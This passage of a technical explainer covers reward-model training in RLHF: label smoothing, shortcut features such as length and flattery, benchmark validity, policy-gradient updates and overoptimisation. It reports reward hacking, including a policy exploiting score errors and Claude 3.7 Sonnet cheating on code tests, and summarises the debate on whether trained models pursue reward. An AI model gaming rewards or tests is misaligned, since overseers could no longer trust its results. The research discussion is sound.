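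In later passes, the 1,000 labels on A and B soon balance out, while the single label for C keeps raising C's score. This is a plausible reason for the overfitting that Ouyang and colleagues saw after several passes. Stopping early can also misrank answers, because after a single step the scores reflect wins minus losses rather than the win rate. An answer with 60 wins and 40 losses would outrank one with 10 wins and no losses.

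### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues' remedy lets training continue but changes the labels along the way:

1. Train the reward model for one pass on the recorded labels, where z is 1 or 0.
2. Compute the model's prediction σ(Δ) for every training pair, and move each label part of the way towards it. The new label is (1 − β)z + βσ(Δ), where β is a number between 0 and 1.
3. Train for another pass on the new labels, and repeat until the scores settle.

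Their experiments with language models used β = 0.7. Here is the effect on two labels, both recorded as a win for A:

| | Model leans towards A | Model leans towards B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of A after one pass | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Residual with the recorded label | −0.40 | −0.70 |
| New label | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Residual with the new label | −0.12 | −0.21 |

The second label has become almost a tie. The residual shrinks to 30% of its former size in both columns, but the method still treats rare and common pairs differently. This is because every label drifts towards the prediction at the same rate, while the scores of a pair move faster the more often the pair appears. For a common pair, the prediction reaches the true share of wins before the labels have moved much, but for a rare pair, the label reaches the prediction first.

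A short calculation shows where they meet. Treat each pair separately, take small steps, and let k be the speed of the lead Δ relative to the speed of the labels. Lead and labels close the gap between them, each in proportion to its speed, so they come to rest where

Δ = k × (share of wins − σ(Δ)).

If k is 0.1 for each comparison in the data, the three-answer example gives:

| Pair | Comparisons | Share of wins | Lead with ordinary training | Lead with smoothing |
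|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1,000 | 73.1% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| C over A | 1 | 100% | no limit | 0.05 |

The lucky win now has almost no effect. When one set of scores covers all three answers, A's wins over B also raise A's score above C's.

An appendix to the paper proves that the scores would all become equal if the procedure ran forever and all comparisons of a pair shared one label. But the algorithm keeps a separate label for each comparison, so the scores can settle at values like those above.

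To test smoothing on language with a known reward, Zhu and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true reward, and called it the gold reward. They used it to simulate labels for the HH-RLHF comparisons, then trained smaller reward models, of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. With ordinary training, the loss on unseen pairs began to rise after one or two passes through the data, but with smoothing it kept falling. A small policy trained on the ordinary reward model began to lose gold reward within a few thousand steps, while one trained on the smoothed reward model kept gaining.

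The simulated labels suit the method because they follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and contain no bias that raters share. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they address only label variance, and that bias may also contribute to both problems.

Later work supports parts of the idea but does not test the method itself. *GRAM* (2025) studies label smoothing, a simpler related method that softens labels by a fixed amount regardless of the model's predictions, and reports that it reduced overfitting in reward models that judge by generating text. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found the usual rule of one training pass too strict. Eight of its eighteen best reward models had trained for two passes, and the extra pass did not in itself harm the policies trained on them.

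### Shortcuts

Enough labels would fix the errors described so far, but not a shortcut, which is a feature that was correlated with preferred answers in the training data and that the reward model scores in place of quality. For example, thorough answers tend to be long, so raters who want thoroughness will often choose the longer answer. The reward model can reduce its loss by learning to detect either thoroughness or just length, and length is much easier to detect. If it learns length, it will score a new answer too highly when that answer is long but empty.

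Long answers may also be better answers, so comparing scores with length across ordinary answers would not show whether the reward model has learned to reward length or quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) changed one feature at a time. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Three people judged every pair, and four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used preference dataset, scored it.

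On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than 50%. Some of the disagreement must come from noise in the human majority, which was based on three votes.

A strong preference for a feature isn't an error if people share it. Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, yet formatting produced the least disagreement with people, about 15%, because people usually chose the list too. With flattery, reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the individual pairs. Commercial language models asked to pick the better answer chose flattery in roughly 75–85% of cases, while people chose it in about half.

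Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. That understates the problem, because the correlations have opposite signs, and people slightly preferred answers with less of the features.

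The researchers looked for the source in 2,500 of the training comparisons. When only one answer used a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. This preference for jargon was small, and some of the jargon in natural answers probably came with real expertise. The reward models still gave higher scores to answers with jargon that added nothing.

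*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests the causal link more directly by planting the shortcut. The researchers added a flattering phrase to part of a preference dataset, making it a strong but unreliable sign of the preferred answer. An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model trained on this data was generally the least accurate on natural examples of the models they compared, especially when they had contaminated much of the data.

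Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to train the reward models out of these shortcuts. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and added the new pair to the training data with the same winner. This further training reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had not favoured these two features more often than people did, so training against them overcorrected.

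The repair hardly changed the models' average scores on RewardBench, the most widely used test of reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as evidence that the repair did not harm the models' general quality. It also means that the average score barely reflected the fault they had repaired.

### Accuracy on recent benchmarks

RewardBench's successor is harder. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, and it passes if the right one gets the highest score. Random scores would pass 25% of the time. The best model in the results of Malik and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, did as follows:

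| Domain | How the researchers identified the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | They had a model write three off-topic answers | 98.4% |
| Safety | Rubrics and manual checks | 96.7% |
| Factual accuracy | Two language models had to agree | 84.6% |
| Mathematics | Majority vote among answers, then manual checks | 77.6% |
| Precise instructions | A program checked the answer | 66.3% |

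One example from the last row is an instruction to answer without the letter u. A reward model fails on a prompt if it scores even one of the three wrong answers above the correct one, so a result of 66.3% among four answers corresponds to between 66% and 89% accuracy on pairs.

The sixth domain contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every rainbow colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between "red" and "green" should be smaller than the gap between right and wrong answers. The top model scored 81.2 in this domain and averaged 84.1 overall.

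These labels record whether an answer passed a check, which is not always what people would prefer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on both. Its benchmark includes 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. It also includes pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, both written by the same model. On these pairs, the reward models' average accuracy ranged from 56% to 69%, where chance is 50%. A naive baseline based on verbosity got 46% overall and 31% on programming tasks. The results are lower than on many benchmarks partly because the wrong answers contain errors a model made without being told to. Benchmark designers often instruct a model to make a mistake, and such mistakes may be easier to spot.

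### Accuracy and calibration

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while calibration depends on the probabilities they imply. If a reward model is well calibrated, then among all pairs where its scores imply an 80% chance that people will choose the higher-scoring answer, people choose that answer 80% of the time.

Suppose a reward model predicts a 90% chance that people prefer the answer it scores higher on 500 pairs, and a 60% chance on another 500. People actually prefer that answer in 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, so the model's accuracy is 70%. Its predictions are 10 points too high on half the pairs and correct on the rest. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual rates weighted by the number of pairs, is therefore 5 points. Narrowing the score gaps in the first group until the model predicts 80% would remove the calibration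 error and leave the accuracy at 70%. A model that predicts 50% for every pair is also perfectly calibrated if people choose the first answer half the time, but its predictions give no information about which answer people prefer.

Overfitting damages calibration in particular. More passes over the training data widen the gaps between scores even when the order stays the same, so a reward model can become overconfident with no change in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found something similar on a dataset of Reddit summaries, where ordinary and smoothed reward models differed little in test accuracy or loss, but the policies trained on them earned clearly different gold rewards.

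Bharadwaj and colleagues use "miscalibration" to mean disagreement with the human majority. Their 39.4% is therefore how often the models ranked answers differently from that majority, and it doesn't show how reliable the models' probabilities were.

### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Developers care about a reward model's accuracy mainly because they hope it predicts how good the trained policy will be. Testing this with people is expensive because each reward model needs its own training run and human evaluation.

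In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used reward models in place of people. They trained ten from the same language model, each on data with a different share of the labels reversed. Each of the ten served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured how often the substitute ordered the answers in RewardBench as the gold reward did. They then optimised a policy against the substitute and divided its gain in gold reward by the gain from optimising the gold reward directly. For example, gains of 1.5 and 2 points would give 0.75.

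They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy itself. The table gives Spearman correlations with the policy's result, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical and 0 that they are unrelated:

| Measure of the reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
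|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench answers | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Accuracy on two new answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy on five new answers per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Wen and colleagues call the relationship between accuracy and outcome weak, though a correlation of 0.75 seems stronger than that. They argue that reward models of similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The match between test prompts and training prompts also mattered. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.610 with results on mathematics in best-of-n sampling, but 0.145 with PPO.

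Calibration did poorly for best-of-n because the method uses only the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which answer it picks. In their PPO runs, Wen and colleagues switched off the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With the penalty on, the scale would matter, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. The experiment therefore doesn't show that calibration is unimportant in ordinary training.

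Wen and colleagues also ask what accuracy ought to predict in the simplest case, where the score is the gold reward plus independent noise and both follow bell curves. They solve their equations numerically, but there is an exact formula. If a is the accuracy on random pairs, the share of any gain in score that is real is

sin²(π(a − ½)).

At 75% accuracy, half of the gain is real, and at 90% accuracy, about nine tenths is. The reward models in the experiment didn't all follow this curve, which suggests that their errors were not independent noise. Shortcuts would have that effect, since they make the reward model err in the same direction on many similar answers. If anything, the experiment understates the effect, because errors from reversing labels at random are probably less systematic than those in real preference data.

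Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness on a dataset of long answers to ambiguous questions. They stopped the training at different points to get reward models with accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They used these to train T5 language models, which are small by current standards. In all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range.

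The evidence is thin. The policies were judged by other reward models rather than by people, and these judges had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, hardly better than the best of the models under test. A judge that is wrong about 30% of the time could give a lower score to a policy that had truly improved. The models under test also became more accurate as they trained longer, so other things that change during training, such as the spread of the scores, may explain the result. Chen and colleagues show their results as surface plots without correlation coefficients, and acknowledge that findings from one dataset and one family of policies may not generalise. There is wider support for the milder claim that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily lead to a stronger policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies that found this.

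The case for benchmarks rests on cost and on what they can rule out. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests. Average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, so anyone who needs a reward model for best-of-n can learn a lot from the table. (This is a Pearson correlation, on different tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with Wen and colleagues' 0.753.)

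For PPO, the benchmark was useful mainly for ruling out weak reward models. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, all starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on their evaluation tasks. The weakest reward models produced weak policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that averaged around 60 on the same tasks. Some of the highest-scoring reward models produced poor policies because they had started from a different language model than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a top-scoring one, instead of downloading the top-scoring model itself.

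Frick and colleagues report less favourable evidence. They trained language models with several reward models and had Chatbot Arena users vote on the results. Among the top reward models, the score on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with those votes. Reward models meant to reflect individual users' tastes are even harder to assess. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that scores on its own benchmark have Spearman correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older benchmarks. A ranking of six models can produce all of these values, and if there were only six, even 0.37 could easily be chance.

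The trained policy writes answers that the test set doesn't contain, so a larger or cleaner test set would not solve every problem. For example, in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on scores from the reward model that topped RewardBench 2, minus a penalty for each answer's length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its results on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training. Penalising length had apparently pushed the policy towards expressing confidence as another way to raise its score.

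Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a repaired reward model from one whose bias has moved to another feature, even if the true reward of every answer in the set is known. They examined 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out that the bias had moved. They recommend optimising at least two different policies against the corrected reward model, then checking the new answers for changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

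## How the policy is updated from the score

Most algorithms that update the policy from scores are policy-gradient methods. Ronald Williams published the first, REINFORCE, in 1992, and PPO is another.

### One policy-gradient step

A single step works like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, each drawn according to its current probabilities. These are on-policy answers.
2. The reward model gives each answer y a score s(y).
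3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, such as the average score of the answers to that prompt. What remains is the advantage, A(y).
4. The algorithm changes the policy's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, with a push proportional to the advantage.

In symbols, the weights θ change by the average over the sampled answers of

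η × A(y) × ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, and η is the step size. The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to raise the log of that probability fastest.

The formula comes from trying to raise the policy's average score, which is the sum of π(y | x)s(y) over all possible answers. Only the probabilities depend on the policy's weights, so the gradient of this sum is the sum of s(y)∇π(y | x). Since ∇π equals π∇ log π, the gradient is also the average of s(y)∇ log π(y | x) over answers the policy writes, so a sample of those answers can be used to estimate it. The algorithm uses nothing from the reward model except the number s(y).

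The baseline makes the estimated update less noisy without changing its average. The average stays the same because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so a push shared by all of them has no effect. Suppose two answers score 101 and 99. Without a baseline, the algorithm pushes up whichever answer it samples, and the small preference for the first shows only after many samples. With a baseline of 100, the first answer gets a push of +1 and the second a push of −1.

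A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the log probability of the answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. The simplest methods therefore give every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer scores well despite one false sentence, the update makes the false sentence more probable along with the rest.

The policy update uses the reward model's score and no human label. Human labels were used earlier to train the reward model, whose weights usually stay fixed while the policy trains. An answer that scores 2.1 therefore produces the same update whether a labeller would have loved it or rejected it.

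### Four differences that are easy to confuse

The policy learns from the advantage, the reward model learns from the residual, and some methods add a third difference, the value error. PPO usually trains an extra network to predict the finished answer's score from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. This value estimate serves as the baseline and lets the advantage vary from token to token. If the estimate is 0.9 and the answer scores 0.7, the value error is 0.2, and training lowers the estimate.

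| Difference | Calculation | What it trains | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | Prediction minus human label | Reward model | The prediction matches the label |
| Advantage | Score minus baseline | Policy | The answer scores as well as the baseline |
| Value error | Value estimate minus score | Value estimate | The estimate predicted the score |
| Score error | Score minus true reward | Nothing | The score is right |

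No model is trained on the score error, because it can be observed only in experiments where the true reward is known. The value error can't replace it, because the value estimate is trained to predict the score. Even a perfect value estimate would therefore include the reward model's mistakes.

The residual and the value error are errors that training is meant to reduce, whereas the advantage compares an answer's score with the policy's usual score. If four answers to a prompt all score 1.9, their advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from them, whether the answers are excellent or share the same mistake.

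### How the score error enters the update

Write the score as s = r + e, where r is the true reward and e is the score error. Averages add up in the same way, so with the average score as the baseline,

A = (r − average r) + (e − average e).

Like the score, the update can be split into the part that the true reward would have produced and the part that the reward model's errors add, but the algorithm computes only their sum.

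Suppose the policy writes four answers, and the reward model scores the first three correctly but gives the last one 1.2 points too many:

| Answer | True reward | Score | True part of the advantage | Error part | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 1.2 | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |

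The update now reinforces the worst answer most strongly. It also makes the second-best answer less probable, whereas the true reward would have made it slightly more probable. The reward model scored the second-best answer correctly, but that score is now below the average, which the inflated score of answer 4 raised from 0.5 to 0.8.

Suppose that these four answers are the only possible ones, that each starts with a probability of 25%, and that the policy has a separate adjustable weight for each. If the step size is chosen for convenience, one step multiplies each probability by e^A (e ≈ 2.718) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the true rewards, the probabilities would become 39%, 26%, 21% and 14%, and the average true reward would rise from 0.50 to 0.63. With the scores, they become 29%, 19%, 16% and 36%. The average score rises from 0.80 to 0.90, so training looks successful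 to anyone watching the scores, but the average true reward falls to 0.47.

Smaller errors do less damage. If answer 4's score is more than 0.4 too high, answer 2's score falls below the average. If the error exceeds 0.67, answer 4 gets a positive advantage. A small step still improves the average true reward until the error reaches 1.04, because the policy gains more from favouring answer 1 over answers 2 and 3 than it loses on answer 4. When all the answers start with equal probability, the gain from a small step is proportional to the covariance between score and true reward, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together.

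An error that is the same for every answer to a prompt cancels out when the baseline is subtracted. If all four scores were 1.2 points too high, their average would also be 1.2 points too high, and the advantages would still be correct. The error cancels exactly when the baseline comes from answers to the same prompt. With one baseline for all prompts, it cancels only on average, and prompts with unusually high or low scores add noise.

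Whether an error cancels depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. If a reward model overscores long answers, the error has no effect on a prompt where all the sampled answers are equally long. Similarly, a very high score for gibberish doesn't matter as long as the policy never writes gibberish.

The policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so it matters whether the reward model's errors follow a pattern. Errors unrelated to any feature of the answers push the weights in different directions on different prompts, and much of their effect averages out. An error that favors longer answers pushes the weights in much the same direction on every prompt where the sampled answers differ in length. A small consistent bias can therefore change the policy more than larger random errors.

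Some methods also rescale the advantages. GRPO, an algorithm from DeepSeek, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. This removes errors that stretch or squeeze all of a prompt's scores by the same factor, but not errors in their order. In the example, the advantages become 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 and 1.26, and the worst answer is still reinforced most strongly. Rescaling can also amplify noise, because if four scores lie within a hundredth of a point of each other, their differences may be mostly noise, and GRPO enlarges them to the usual size.

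### Why a perfectly accurate reward model can be slow

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still produce a small update, because the size of the update depends on the spread of the scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. If scores of 0.55, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.45 replace the four true rewards, accuracy is still 100%, but the advantages are a tenth of their former size, and so is the update.

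In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Noam Razin and colleagues measure this spread as the variance of the scores over the answers the policy currently writes. This variance is half the average squared gap between the scores of two such answers. It is 0.13 for the four true rewards and 0.0013 for the compressed scores.

Razin and colleagues prove that when this variance is low, both the score and the true reward rise slowly. Their lower bound on the training time scales as the variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes the bound ten times larger. Earlier work had shown that the gradient becomes tiny when the variance is low, and the new proof shows that it does not quickly grow again once training is under way.

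A second theorem shows that a less accurate reward model can raise the true reward faster than a perfectly accurate one. For example, a prompt might have 1,000 possible answers, and a reward model might score one very good answer far above the rest but rank the other 999 in exactly the wrong order. This reward model ranks only about 0.2% of pairs correctly. Yet training on it quickly raises the true reward if the policy already writes the good answer sometimes, because the policy soon concentrates on that answer. Training on a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to achieve the same gain if it gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate weight for each answer, which no language model has.

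Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, as the policy and first trained it to imitate example answers. The gold reward came from ArmoRM, a strong public reward model. They relabelled 80% of the UltraFeedback preference dataset with ArmoRM and used it to train five reward models. For each reward model, they replaced UltraFeedback's answers for a different share of the prompts, from none to all, with pairs that the policy had written and ArmoRM had labelled.

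They made a sixth reward model by compressing the gold reward so that it separated answers less but kept their order. Finally, they put all the rewards on a common scale, so that differences in variance would not merely reflect different units:

| Reward used for training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
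| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They trained the policy with each reward for six passes over the remaining prompts, three times each. The algorithm was RLOO, which takes the average score of the other answers to the same prompt as the baseline for each answer. (With four answers, this makes every advantage a third larger than subtracting the overall average would.)

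Training on the compressed gold reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. More surprisingly, training on the gold reward itself was also slower at first than training on the best of the imperfect models. Judging by the table, this is probably because the gold reward gave the policy's answers fairly similar scores, which made the updates small, while the imperfect models scored the same answers further apart. These larger differences were partly wrong, but they agreed with the gold reward enough to raise it faster.

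That early lead did not last with longer training. The gold reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could start to fall. Once the policy has made the improvements that raise both the score and the gold reward, a larger share of each update comes from the reward model's errors. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with less change from the reference policy.

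Razin and colleagues then correlated the properties of the reward models with the gains after one pass. These are Pearson correlations:

| Property of the reward model | Gain in the score used for training | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.933 | −0.507 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.676 | 0.940 |

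The reported rank correlations are consistent with a set of six rewards, the five trained models and the compressed gold reward. The negative correlation between accuracy on the policy's own answers and the gain in score comes entirely from the compressed reward, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. The five trained models rank in the same order for variance as for that accuracy, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which reward models one includes.

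Only one order of the gains in gold reward after one pass fits all the rank correlations. The model trained with the policy's answers on 50% of prompts gave the largest gain, followed by those with 75%, 100% and 25%, then the compressed gold reward, and finally the model with 0%. The widest spread therefore didn't give the largest gain. The 0% model was the least accurate of the five models on the policy's own answers, although it was the most accurate on UltraFeedback's.

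A second experiment shows more directly that widely spread scores aren't enough to make a reward model effective. Razin and colleagues trained policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring one, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. Because it was inaccurate, these gains didn't carry over to the gold reward. The best reward model also differed between policies. A reward model can give widely different scores to one policy's typical answers and nearly equal scores to another's. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues found that top-ranked reward models sometimes produced poor policies.

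Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 increases their spread, which would help in the four-answer example with exact gradients. In practice, however, the gradient is estimated from a few samples. When the variance is low, noise can dominate the estimate, and scaling up the scores amplifies the noise too. In preliminary tests, scaling did not change the pattern of the results. Razin and colleagues suggest that sampling more answers per prompt or training the reward model to leave wider margins might help, but they leave open how best to raise the variance.

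### What the policy comes to pursue

The slow progress under the gold reward shows that a policy can fall short even when the score is right. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls this kind of failure the reward-result gap. The definition uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from behaviour a reward that the behaviour would maximise. The gap is the difference between the reward model and the reward that a perfect version of this method would recover from the policy.

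A gap between the reward model's scores and the policy's behavior can exist even when the scores have no error. Suppose a reward model always gives 1 to correct solutions of a hard problem and 0 to all others. If the policy never writes a correct solution, all its answers score 0 and the advantages are zero, so it doesn't improve and behaves as if correctness earned no reward. Leike and colleagues list other causes of this gap, including rewards of the wrong size, training that stalls early, and inputs unlike those seen in training.

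The reward-result gap is easier to define than to measure, because a policy's behaviour is usually consistent with many rewards. For example, a policy that always gives the same answer is optimal for every reward that ranks this answer first, however it ranks the rest. Still, the idea has a practical consequence. Leike and colleagues suggest that a reward model may have to suit the weaknesses of a particular policy as well as record what people want. The results with the compressed gold reward support this suggestion.

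Their definition concerns the reward that a policy *seems* to optimise. It leaves open whether the policy actually does aim at it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that a trained policy usually won't aim at reward. He calls a system a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward, and he thinks training is unlikely to make reward a system's primary goal. In a later note, he limited the claim to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

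In the step described above, the score multiplies a change to the weights. The policy doesn't normally receive the score as an input, and nothing in the formula requires the policy to represent it. Turner argues from this that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing trash and bins when the button is pressed, so the update strengthens the computations that find trash and put it away. On his account, if the robot later learns that the button causes these updates, it has no reason to press the button itself, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses.

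Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want reward. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it produced people who care about friends, food and children, and seldom about fitness itself. Selection for reward also favours everything correlated with reward. If a game rewards reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours a policy that heads for red objects just as much as one that heads for the reward.

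Paul Christiano, who was first author on the 2017 paper about learning from human preferences, gave the main reply in the comments below Turner's essay. He argued that a system that understands its situation well will usually earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should tend to favour the first strategy. The two strategies lead to different actions during ordinary training because real rewards never match the task perfectly.

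In the four-answer example, the reward model would give 1.0 to a policy that always wrote the best answer and 1.2 to one that wrote whatever scored highest. Training can favour the second policy wherever the score is wrong. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that a model trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer will get the highest rating.

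This doesn't settle the matter, because there is a third kind of policy. If answer 4 scored so well because of its confident tone, a policy that had only learned to sound confident would also get 1.2, without representing scores or raters. A few consistent errors in the reward model could produce a few such habits. If the errors are many and differ from prompt to prompt, a general ability to predict the score becomes more useful. Turner replied that training won't necessarily find a strategy just because it would earn a higher reward. Steve Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, preferred a weaker claim, that such a system won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. He pointed out that other features of training can favour a policy even when it earns slightly less.

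Whether training leads to reward maximisation also depends on the algorithm. Turner accepts that some idealised methods, such as value iteration, lead to it. Value iteration computes the value of every state of a simple world until it arrives at an optimal policy. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* (2024), a question posted to the same community, reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

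Language models complicate Turner's argument in a way he acknowledged but did not analyse. The robot in his example starts with no information about reward. A language model has usually been trained on text about reinforcement learning, grading and human raters before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it may already reason about what a grader would score highly, and an update could strengthen that reasoning.

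In a review posted under *Reward is not the optimization target*, Olli Järviniemi defends the essay's basic point, that a trained system does not by definition pursue reward, but considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely. His example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes cheated on the automated tests meant to check its code. A model that pursues reward could behave this way, but so could one that has acquired a habit of making tests pass. To distinguish the two, researchers could tell a policy that the grading had changed. A policy that pursued the score would change its answers before any further training, while one with fixed habits would not. Researchers would still have to rule out that the policy changed its answers only because it took the news as an instruction.

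## Why optimising the score enlarges its error

Optimisation can enlarge the score error without changing the policy. Best-of-n sampling, for example, picks answers whose scores are too high on average, even if the reward model's errors average zero over everything the policy writes.

### How selection picks out errors

Suppose the true rewards of a policy's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an error that follows the same curve and is independent of the true reward. The reward model then ranks 75% of random pairs of answers correctly.

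The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 answers scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. True reward and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so each supplies half of that lead:

| Answers sampled (n) | Score of the chosen answer | Its true reward | Its score error |
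|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The reward model is the same in every row, but a larger n gives more answers the chance to win because the model happens to overrate them. The chosen answers are better than the policy's average, but by only half as much as their scores suggest. A perfect reward model would have chosen answers worth 1.77 among 16 and 3.24 among 1,000.

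The earlier formula for independent bell curves used the reward model's accuracy to calculate what share of a gain in score is real. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) express the same share as the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the score. If the errors had half the standard deviation of the true reward, 80% of the gain would be real. If they had twice the standard deviation, only 20% would be.

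Reinforcement learning has the same effect more gradually, because the answers each update makes more probable have positive errors more often than the rest.

### What makes the true reward fall

The true reward keeps rising in the table. Independent bell-curve errors make the gain in true reward smaller but can't turn it into a loss, because each extra point of score comes with half a point of true reward, however high the score already is. The true reward can rise and then fall only if the relationship between score and true reward changes at high scores.

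One possible reason is that the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as t grows. If only the errors have a heavy tail, an extremely high score is most likely the result of one enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses selection that keeps only answers scoring above a threshold. It proves that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the kept answers returns to the policy's original average as the threshold rises. Extreme selection therefore loses the improvement that moderate selection produces.

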